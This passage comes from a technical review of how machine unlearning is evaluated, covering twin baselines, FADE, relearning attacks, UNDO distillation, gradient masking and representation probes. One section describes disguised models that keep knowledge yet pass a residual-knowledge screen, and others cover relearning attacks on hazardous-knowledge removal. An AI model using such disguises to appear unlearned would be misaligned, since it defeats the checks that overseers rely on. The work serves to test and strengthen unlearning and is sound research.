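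Gradient ascent removed the false answers but often failed to bring back the true ones. NPO restored the true answers in most cases. The two types of method had scored similarly on earlier benchmarks, which tested only forgetting and general ability. Restoration worked better when the clean model had been confident of a fact, and worse when the passages mixed the falsehoods with unrelated material. The methods had no access to the correct facts, so the restored answers must have come from knowledge that survived the corruption. RESTOR therefore tests whether a method can undo interference. This is easier to check than ignorance because the right behaviour is a specific answer.

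### Comparing whole answers

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked TOFU twins for the profession of a deleted author's father, which the twins had to guess. One twin gave a high probability to "a professional videographer" and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", and two others trained with different random seeds favoured many of the same guesses. An unlearned model that matched the twins would make similar guesses, but TOFU's truth ratio uses only the six answers supplied with each question.

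Their alternative, called FADE, compares the answers that the models themselves produce. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the twin and 100 from the unlearned model, and calculate how probable each answer is under both models:

FADE = average over the twin's answers of log(p_twin / p_unlearned) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(p_unlearned / p_twin)

The first term is large if the unlearned model assigns low probability to the twin's answers, and the second is large if the twin assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the twin gives each a probability of 0.5. If the unlearned model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, FADE is 0.88. If they are 0.999 and 0.001, FADE is 3.4. Identical models score zero, but training is random, so the realistic goal is the score between twins trained with different seeds.

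Cho and colleagues finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TOFU and tried five unlearning methods. None came close to the FADE score between twins. NPO and a method that trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" both levelled off far from it. With gradient ascent, with or without retained data, FADE rose during unlearning, so the model moved away from the twin. The most striking mismatch between FADE and forget quality came from inverted hinge loss. After unlearning 20 authors with this method, the model had nearly perfect forget quality and kept most of its general ability, but it repeated the word "the" when asked about the profession of an author's father.

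In another of their examples, gradient ascent improved forget quality from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model still reproduced the deleted answers word for word. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ is still a clear failure, so this is weaker evidence against forget quality than it seems. The score would mislead only someone who took the improvement for partial success.

FADE has no upper bound, so a few extremely small probabilities can dominate it. The twin's loss on "a professional videographer" was 1.2, while the loss of the model unlearned with gradient ascent was 1,856. A model can therefore get a very poor FADE score because it is broken, whether or not it still holds the deleted facts. FADE measures how far a model is from the twin, and other tests have to establish whether that distance comes from leftover knowledge or damage.

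Scores for image generators disagree in the same way. Cho and colleagues trained a generator on pictures in 50 artistic styles and twins without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. The usual score is the share of pictures that a classifier doesn't recognize as the deleted style. Two unlearning methods scored 98% to 100%, about the same as the twins. But for Monet, the distance from the twin, measured by FADE, rose from 84 before unlearning to 335 with one method and 181 with the other, while two twins were only 0.27 apart. When asked for a Van Gogh, the twins produced pictures in a wrong but consistent style, with wavy brown and blue backgrounds. The unlearned models produced bland pictures in no particular style, so a user could tell that someone had removed Van Gogh.

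### Testing the scores on models with known histories

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores themselves. The researchers trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 20 TOFU authors, in formats such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 versions on similar data without those facts. A good score should be higher for every model that learned the facts than for any model that didn't. They rated each score by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen model with the facts than for a randomly chosen model without them, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

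They then applied each score to unlearned models that it rated as successful, and checked whether the result changed after two interventions. The first was quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, and the second was further training on the forget set, with the twin for comparison. A relearning result of 1 means the score recovered no faster in the unlearned models than in the twin, and 0.5 means it recovered roughly twice as much.

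| Score | Separates the two groups | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of the right answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, did best overall. The truth ratio best separated the two groups, but many models that counted as unlearned by that measure recovered the facts much faster than the twin did.

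These results don't validate TOFU's forget quality. Dorna and colleagues tested a modified truth ratio directly rather than through a p-value. Their ratio divides the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities. Also, each of the 60 models had either been trained on the facts or not, and none had been trained to suppress them. A score can separate those two groups perfectly and still miss suppression, which is presumably why the truth ratio did so much worse under relearning.

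Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by combining forgetting, privacy and utility into one score between 0 and 1. SimNPO came first with 0.53, partly because its forgetting score of 0.32 was close to the twin's 0.31. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy, because it forgot far too much. The twin itself scored only 0.58 overall because its forgetting score was low, so a method that forgot more than the twin and matched it on everything else would outrank it. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

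### How much twins differ from each other

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran every test on the twin that they ran on unlearned models. They used nine language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell.

In each of the 45 cells, Yang and Yeung continued a model's pretraining on Wikipedia text mixed with eight facts about nonsense names, four to forget and four to keep. They trained the twin on the same stream of text without the four facts to forget. If there were no facts to keep, a method could succeed by restoring the model from before the extra training. They then applied five unlearning methods with various settings, which produced 820 candidates in total.

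A common way to judge such candidates is to compare their predictions with the twin's on the wordings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that this comparison rated as adequate and tested them on reworded versions of the facts. On the new wordings, the candidates' loss on the facts they were meant to forget averaged 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below the level for facts a model has never learned, with a confidence interval of 2.48 to 3.16. This difference corresponds to about 17 times the probability. The candidates still had much of the knowledge, although they resembled the twin on the original wordings.

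Gradient ascent, NPO and a method that pulls predictions back towards those of the pretrained model all train on particular wordings. Between 77% and 87% of their candidates still had detectable knowledge of the facts to be forgotten when tested with other wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly caused forgetting across wordings but also damaged knowledge of the facts to be kept. One of these methods trains a separate copy of the model on only the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

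A difference of 2.82 nats is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two honest retraining runs. Yang and Yeung therefore rebuilt the twin three times in one cell from each family and compared the loss on each fact between rebuilds. The 90th percentile of these differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. The residual knowledge in the candidates is thus about three times the median noise. But in the Qwen family, which had the highest noise, two twins could differ by nearly 3 nats on a single fact, so a comparison with one twin on one fact would be almost no evidence. Three rebuilds per family are also too few to estimate the noise precisely.

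They next tried to certify candidates with fixed limits. A candidate had to show no detectable residual knowledge and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to be kept. It also had to pass a round trip, in which they retaught it the forgotten facts and checked that its predictions on other text were within 0.5 nats of the original model's. They assumed that any damage from unlearning would remain after reteaching.

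Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but this is weak evidence against them because the limits were too strict for even the twin, which passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. The twin met the limit on retained facts in 11 cells and the limit on the round trip in 7. The original model had learned the retained facts and undergone no unlearning, yet it met the limit on those facts in only 4 cells, because models of this size hadn't memorized them well enough. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, mostly because extra training steps change a model whatever the training data.

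Yang and Yeung then set the limits relative to the twin and the original model, with allowances for the noise in each family. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where noise made the limits loosest. Only 4 passed when the tightest family's tolerance was applied to all families. In those 15 cells, the best candidate by the new standard was on average 0.80 nats from the twin on reworded forget facts, while the candidate that best matched the twin on the trained wordings was 5.17 nats away. The new standard selected candidates partly by their distance on reworded facts, so the comparison favours it, but the 5.17 figure is informative even without the comparison.

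### Screening without a twin

Outside an experiment, a developer usually has no twin. Yang and Yeung's test for residual knowledge doesn't need one. It uses the pretrained model from before the facts arrived, along with some probe facts of the same kind that no model has ever seen. For each fact, the screen calculates

Δ = loss of the candidate − loss of the pretrained model

on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. If the candidate knows nothing about the forgotten facts, their Δ values should be mixed in with those of the probes. If they are mostly lower, the candidate still has some knowledge of them. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss corrects for the fact that some sentences are easier to predict than others.

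Suppose the four forgotten facts have Δ values between −4 and −2, and the 16 probes have values between −1 and 1. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 facts from 20, so the chance that the four forgotten facts would be the lowest by luck is 1 in 4,845. Correcting for testing 20 candidates at once lowers the threshold for rejection to 0.0025, and this result still meets it. With only four probes, there are 70 ways to choose 4 facts from 8, so the probability can't fall below 1 in 70, which is too high to reject any candidate. An earlier version of the screen with four probes rejected none of the 820 candidates, however much they retained, while the version with 16 rejected 498.

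Yang and Yeung validated the screen with held-out wordings on models whose state they knew. It rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the twin in 44. Passing the screen doesn't show that a candidate matches the twin. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level, because the screen tests for too little forgetting but not for too much.

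This gap lets disguised models pass. In one disguise, the researchers left the original model intact and added a penalty that made the answers to the forgotten questions less likely. The model kept all its knowledge but had a high loss, and it passed the screen in 28 cells. When the researchers added the other tests that don't involve retraining, including a check that the loss was close to the twin's, the model still passed in 12 cells because the penalty happened to push the loss to about the right level. A relearning test would expose it, since the model would regain the facts at once.

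In another disguise, a filter sent questions about forgotten names to the pretrained model and everything else to the original model. The screen detected this in 35 cells because the forgotten names had Δ values of exactly zero, while training had slightly changed the original model's losses on the probes. A filter that also sent the probes to the pretrained model would presumably avoid detection.

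The screen fails differently on TOFU, where it rejected every candidate. The TOFU twin was never trained on the deleted answers but predicts them fairly well, because the answers for all the authors follow the same style. Its loss is between 0.5 and 2 nats on the deleted answers and about 8 on new probe questions. A perfectly unlearned model would match the twin, so the screen would flag it as still retaining the deleted facts.

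Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit. Two situations can look identical to an evaluator without a twin, even though the retained data lets a model infer the forgotten fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two, but the evaluator must reach the same verdict in both. Under the theorem's assumptions, an evaluator without a twin can choose a correct candidate only if its observations determine how well the twin would have predicted the forgotten facts. The argument has the same structure as the proof that forget-only methods can't always match retraining, with the evaluator in place of the unlearning method.

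An evaluator may at least be able to recognize the hard cases. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence for a fact into the pretrained model's prompt and measured how well the model then predicted the fact. In a controlled experiment that varied how strongly the retained text implied each fact, an estimate based on this measurement had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the twin and the original model. But the estimate was off by 1.7 nats on average, and making it requires knowing which retained text is relevant.

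### Planting text during pretraining

In all these experiments, the model sees the planted text only after it has learned language and most of its knowledge. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, planted the text during pretraining instead. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained only on ordinary web text, while the other trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted between documents. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that the ordinary model wouldn't see those texts. The project took 200,000 GPU hours.

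The planted texts make up 0.016% of the larger corpus. The researchers chose at random how often each one appeared, from zero to 256 times. In the largest model, a simple attack based on the loss could almost perfectly distinguish biographies that appeared 64 times or more from those that never appeared. For biographies that appeared once, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. By this measure, a single appearance leaves hardly any difference for an unlearning method to remove.

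In the smaller models, text planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text planted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. A benchmark that adds its text in a final round of finetuning therefore tests unlearning on text the model learned unusually recently. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that recently learned text is also the slowest to unlearn.

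Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using passages from little-known books and biographies that had each appeared 256 times in its training data. Half the passages were to be forgotten and half kept. They tried three methods, each with a range of settings: RMU, the circuit-breaking method of Zou and colleagues, and the newer SatImp. The goal was to match the ordinary model, trained without the planted text, on the passages to be forgotten, and to match the original model on everything else.

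None of the three methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All of them moved the model towards the ordinary one on the texts to be forgotten, but they also damaged its memory of the texts to be kept and its performance on held-out text. The methods had used Wikipedia text as their retain set, so the researchers repeated the test using the texts to be kept instead, which should have made those texts easier to protect. The general pattern was the same, and RMU and circuit breaking did worse.

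The ordinary model isn't exactly the twin the test requires, because it lacks all of the planted text, while a retrained model would lack only the half to be forgotten. Wei and colleagues therefore built the target by combining the ordinary model's results on that half with the original model's results on the rest. No single trained model produced that combination, and a true retrained model might predict the forgotten biographies somewhat better than the ordinary model does, since it would have learned their format from the others. This difference wouldn't explain the damage to the biographies that the model was supposed to keep.

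### Planted facts and spread-out knowledge

Planted facts are useful because they are isolated, but this also limits what they can show. Knowledge of a subject such as virology comes from thousands of overlapping documents, so removing one may have no detectable effect.

*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) found that a model retrained without a record can still predict it well when related records remain. The paper studies models that predict numerical properties of materials, where many records describe close relatives. It defines the deletion floor as the expected loss on a deleted record after retraining without it. In synthetic data, on a scale where 1 is the model's ordinary test error, the floor was 0.326 when the deleted record had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained, and 0.020 when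 15 remained.

That is the correct outcome for a request to delete one record, but a failure if the aim is to remove knowledge of the subject from the model. Polat and colleagues show that the two aims conflict mathematically. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and retraining gives an average loss of 0.1, an unlearned model with an average loss of 0.5 can't satisfy the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0 unless ε is at least log 5 (about 1.6), which allows some outcomes to be five times as likely as under retraining.

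Planted text also teaches a model little beyond the text itself. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from several standard tests into their training data. The models memorized these questions but, with small exceptions, did no better on other questions from the same tests, and they did worse on one test of common-sense reasoning. A benchmark built from such text can measure whether a method removes a memorized answer, but not whether it can remove an ability that the model built up from many sources and can apply to new questions. Measuring that requires a twin trained without the whole skill or subject.

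## Small models pretrained with and without a skill

Researchers can afford to train such a twin from scratch if the model is small, and they can remove a skill almost completely if it is easy to recognize in the training data. Languages are convenient for this because a computer can sort Korean web pages from English ones with few mistakes. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small models with and without Korean. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves just like its never-trained baseline has really lost the skill. (They are a different group from the one behind MUSE.)

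### Equal outputs, unequal relearning

The original model has 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The baseline has the same architecture but was trained only on the English text.

They then trained the original model to imitate the baseline, using a form of distillation in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree exactly. It has the same form as the first term of FADE but compares single tokens instead of whole answers.

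Half the text was English and half was Korean, so the student learned to match the baseline's performance in both languages, including its poor performance in Korean. A developer couldn't use this as an unlearning method, because it requires the baseline that unlearning is meant to replace. It is an ideal case because, if training on outputs could remove a skill, this method should do it.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained another student the same way, but from random weights. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, leaving three models with nearly identical outputs: the baseline, a student that had previously been trained on Korean, and a student that never had.

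All three then trained on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is 0.8% of the Korean that the original model had seen. The researchers repeated the test with ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that had once known Korean regained it quickly. The fresh student and the baseline both learned it more slowly, at about the same rate. The pattern was the same at every learning rate.

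The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters, with multiplication and division as the skill to remove and addition and subtraction as the skill to keep. The problems were either plain equations or word problems, such as one about sharing 24 cookies among students. The original model trained on all four operations mixed with English text, while the baseline got extra English text in place of multiplication and division. The outputs again matched, but the student made from the original model relearned multiplication and division much faster.

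The baseline also improves during these tests, so an unlearned model should be compared with the baseline's learning curve. Suppose that after 500 steps of the same training, an unlearned model solves 45% of multiplication problems and the baseline solves 40%. Only five percentage points could come from leftover knowledge, though the 45% score on its own would make the unlearning look like a failure.

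Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, and training a student model to imitate the baseline changes its weights only as much as the imitation requires. Whatever the original model used to process Korean can stay in place without affecting the student's predictions. The student would still score almost perfectly on a metric that compares only outputs, such as FADE.

Part of its lead may come from longer training. By the time of the relearning test, it had trained for about twice as long as the fresh student, and a model with more training may learn anything faster. Plantinga and colleagues addressed a similar concern by training their control model on a different language first. The equivalent control here would be a student that had learned Japanese before imitating the baseline.

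### Distilling into fresh or damaged weights

The fresh student relearned the skill as slowly as the baseline, although it had learned only from the baseline's outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a teacher that a developer could have, an unlearned model. Their method, unlearn-and-distill, first suppresses the skill with standard unlearning, then trains a model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model.

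The experiments covered three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the texts to be forgotten. At the highest learning rate tried for the language models, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were trained to imitate, and in some cases almost as slowly as the baseline.

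RMU did worst in the arithmetic version. Its unlearned model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. The teacher filters what the student can learn. The student learns nothing from the teacher's noise, but some of the skill can get through where suppression is incomplete. This saves a great deal of labelling, because unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but the student still needs a full training run.

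A second method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), shortens that run by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from random weights:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 they are entirely random, as in a new model. For example, if a weight is 0.80, the noise is 0.50, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned model until it recovers 95% of its performance on the skills to keep, or has been through the pretraining data once.

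To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues used the baseline as one end of a scale:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_baseline − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. If P is 80% for the unlearned model, 40% for the baseline and 50% for the UNDO model, the robustness is 0.75. A value of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it did as well as never training on the skill.

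For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used for repair, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. β made much less difference. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the baseline's robustness with 60 to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

That figure counts training steps. A distillation step also has to run the teacher on the same text, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the compute. If the steps are otherwise equal, the method takes between 80% and 107% of the compute of retraining, and most of the saving disappears. The method makes more sense for developers who were going to distil anyway, as many do to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. The only extra compute they need is for the unlearning that comes first.

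UNDO did less well on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a released model with 2 billion parameters, using α = 0.25 and no noise, so the damage only shrank every weight by a quarter. The resulting models resisted relearning better than ordinary unlearned ones, but scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus, compared with 20 to 35% in the smaller experiments. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also compared UNDO only with other unlearning methods, not with a Gemma model trained without the hazardous material.

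### Can unlearning be both cheap and robust?

A few months later Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, argued in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that a network's weights form one structure that supports many behaviours at once, so nobody can simply cut out a skill. Most unlearning methods barely change this structure, so a little finetuning reconnects it to the outputs. Removing a skill properly means rebuilding the structure, and the compute required depends on how much of it has to change. If Lee is right, the search for a robust method that needs little compute may be misguided, and "the goal itself may be incoherent".

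On this view, a developer must either keep the model from learning the skill at all, or damage the model until the relevant structure no longer exists and then repair the rest. Lee calls damage necessary but not sufficient. The amount needed will vary with the model's size, its training and the skill, and only a relearning test can show whether the damage was enough.

The experiments support this view in part. They show that training on outputs can succeed perfectly by its own measure and still leave a skill recoverable. They are weaker evidence about methods for finding a skill in the weights or activations. Korean also made up half of the original model's training data, whereas a subject that appears in one document in ten thousand may leave a much smaller structure behind. Lee admits having no formal proof that finetuning must take the easy route of reconnecting old structure, and allows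 that sparse, fully interpretable networks might make it possible to remove skills with little compute.

Lee also accepts that suppression is enough for some threats. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers finetune it may only need the model to stop showing a skill, and methods that take little compute can do that. These methods must still withstand reworded prompts and other tricks that recover suppressed knowledge without training. Lee thinks these methods have no chance against someone who has the weights and can finetune the model at will.

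Since then, several groups have made relearning harder without anything close to full retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a model with 7 billion parameters and scores it as one minus its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 0.75. After relearning on 60 examples, a model unlearned with NPO scored 0.37, and one unlearned with NPO and the paper's addition scored 0.64. This is a clear improvement, but relearning on 60 examples is a far milder attack than relearning on 8 million tokens. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also achieves lower accuracy after relearning, with little loss of general ability. Its method works on the minor components of a model's representations, which are the directions in which its activations vary least.

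*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original ones is a poor guide to how well the model resists relearning, because random changes and harm to useful skills also increase that distance. Earlier work had suggested that greater distance meant more resistance. The paper's own measure, which penalizes disruption to what the model should keep, predicted resistance more reliably across several methods and model families. This fits Lee's claim that damage isn't sufficient. It also suggests that well-aimed changes might achieve more than UNDO, which damages every weight in the same way.

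### Filters that miss things

Lee's other suggestion is to prepare for removal before training begins. Gradient routing, a 2024 technique, does this by sending what a model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of weights that developers can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and compared it with models trained on filtered data. The comparison is also a good test of the filtered baselines.

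The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. Each layer of the network has 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 4,096 other processing units. SGTM reserves one head and 64 units per layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off so that the model learns to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

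The labels came from Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues gave each article the topic with the highest score, which put 3.7% of all tokens under biology. They then trained two baselines on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Labels for whole articles are bound to miss some biology. For example, if an article on antibiotics were labeled as medicine, the weak filter would leave its paragraphs about bacteria in the corpus.

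Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach a given loss. In the table, a penalty of 95% means a model predicts biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. The last column gives the number of finetuning steps each model needed to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model.

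| Model | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on other subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on other subjects because they trained for as many steps as the unfiltered model, so more of those steps were on other subjects.

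The SGTM model trained on every biology article and still ended up worse at biology than either filtered model. Its biology loss was also higher than theirs at checkpoints with equal loss on other subjects, so general weakness doesn't explain the gap. The filtered models probably learned some biology from articles with other labels, so using them as a baseline would set the zero point of a test slightly too high.

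How much the choice of filter matters depends on the comparison. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps to relearn biology, so it falls short of both filtered models. The strictly filtered model needed 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens, which is two thirds of all the biology in the corpus. The two filtered models differ by only 25 steps, which would matter when judging a method that came close to the baseline. The strictly filtered model may have been slower because less biology had leaked into its training data, or because it also lacked the chemistry and medicine that make biology easier to learn.

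The relearning result for SGTM calls for similar caution, because its model was slightly weaker overall and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on other subjects. In that comparison, the SGTM model's relearning curve eventually merged with the weakly filtered model's.

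To study labelling errors directly, the researchers needed data with known labels. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and trained models with up to 64 million parameters on both versions. The aim was to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They withheld the label from a chosen share of the Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them.

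Filtering failed quickly, as the loss on Spanish fell sharply when even a few Spanish stories got through. SGTM held up much better. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up with only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Shilov and colleagues call the second number divided by the first leakage. It is about 0.7% here and 100% by definition for a filter, because an ordinary model learns in full from whatever the filter lets through.

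The explanation seems to be that specialization reinforces itself. Once the labelled stories have taught the reserved weights some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories also change mainly those weights. The researchers checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled examples affect each group of weights. Leakage also fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Two languages with different vocabularies are also easier to separate than biology and medicine.

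Real filters miss some of the text they should remove and remove some they should keep. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. The missed 2% may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of bad documents needed to affect a model stayed about the same at every model size. If accidental leftovers behave the same way, a larger corpus will need a more accurate filter to produce an equally clean baseline.

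SGTM requires developers to decide before training what they may want to remove, and a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. The models were also too small to test for dangerous skills, so the evidence consists of losses on Wikipedia articles. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) eases the restriction on timing by applying the same kind of masking to already trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Training on hazardous text changes only designated subnetworks, which developers can then remove.

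### Comparing internal representations

Relearning tests detect leftover knowledge indirectly, by its effect on later training. Comparing a model's activations with those of retrained models is more direct. Most such comparisons use image classifiers, because they are small enough to retrain many times.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied seven methods to make it unlearn one class. They also retrained the classifier ten times without that class, using different random seeds, to see how much the retraining runs differ.

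Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like Plantinga and colleagues' comparison of speech clips, it depends on which inputs each model represents as similar. Each model gives a table of similarities between every pair of images, and CKA measures how well two such tables agree:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per image, and XXᵀ and YYᵀ are the similarity tables. The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator scales that sum so that 1 means perfect agreement.

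The researchers also trained linear probes to recognize the forgotten class from each model's activations. Finally, they finetuned the models on five images of that class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones. The table shows the results for four of the methods.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
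| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% | never |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 |

All four methods look successful from the outputs. But for all seven, CKA was between 0.017 and 0.630, well below the range of 0.777 to 0.836 found among retrained models. SCRUB and Amnesiac left the classifier less like a retrained one than it had been before unlearning. Yong and colleagues repeated the check with five more measures, resampling the ten retrained models to account for chance. Another retrained model, held out as a control, fell within the expected range on five of the six measures and gave an unclear result on the other. Six of the seven methods fell outside the expected range on all six measures, and the seventh fell outside it on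 four.

A low CKA, like a high FADE score, could mean hidden knowledge, damage or both. Of the four, Amnesiac's activations were the least like a retrained model's, but it didn't relearn the class in the time allowed. POUR-D's were the most similar, and it relearned about three times as fast as the retrained models. SCRUB relearned fastest, but by then its accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to zero.

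The retrained models varied too, and only seven of the ten reached 90% accuracy. Each of the other methods had only three runs. The classifiers also started from weights pretrained on a different set of photographs, which may have made the retrained models more alike than models trained from scratch would be.

Yong and colleagues also prove that identical outputs don't guarantee identical representations. Suppose a model's last layer adds two activations to get its output. Activations of 2 and 3 then give the same output, 5, as activations of 4 and 1. The model could therefore shift its activations for every forgotten image by +2 and −2 without changing its answers, and a probe could detect the shift. Real classifiers have hundreds of activations feeding a few outputs, so many such shifts are possible.

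### What a probe finds in a model that never saw the class

Probe results can be misleading without a baseline. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that probes could recover forgotten classes from most unlearned models with high accuracy. But they also probed retrained models, which had never trained on the missing class, and the probe still recognized it 77.35% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was higher than the 75.00% for the original model. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of objects has features that also help distinguish a new kind, so a simple probe trained on labelled examples can identify it.

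This changes how the other results look:

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, ten classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02% | 75.00% | 75.90% |
| Retrained | 77.35% | 85.20% | 60.94% |
| Random labels | 92.49% | 79.00% | 72.08% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 72.40% | 66.92% |
| Gradient ascent plus retained data | 67.09% | 67.20% | 62.32% |

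Training on random labels for the forgotten images leaves a CIFAR-10 classifier with clearly more information about them than retraining does. When the forgotten set was a single CIFAR-100 class, every method that Gao and colleagues tested had lower probe accuracy than the retrained model, so the methods' high probe accuracies are not evidence of leftover knowledge. With ten forgotten classes, the retrained model's probe accuracy was lower, and every method scored above it.

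Probe accuracy also depends on how researchers train both the probe and the underlying network. The two papers used the same architecture on CIFAR-10, but probe accuracy on their retrained models was 45.1% and 77.35%. A probe result is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

Gao and colleagues offer firmer evidence about how the usual unlearning methods work. They froze every layer except the last, which turns activations into class scores, and ran the same methods on that layer alone. In most cases the classifiers forgot the class and kept their accuracy on the others about as well as when the methods could change every weight. The activations entering the last layer were still exactly those of the original model, but ordinary accuracy tests did not show this.

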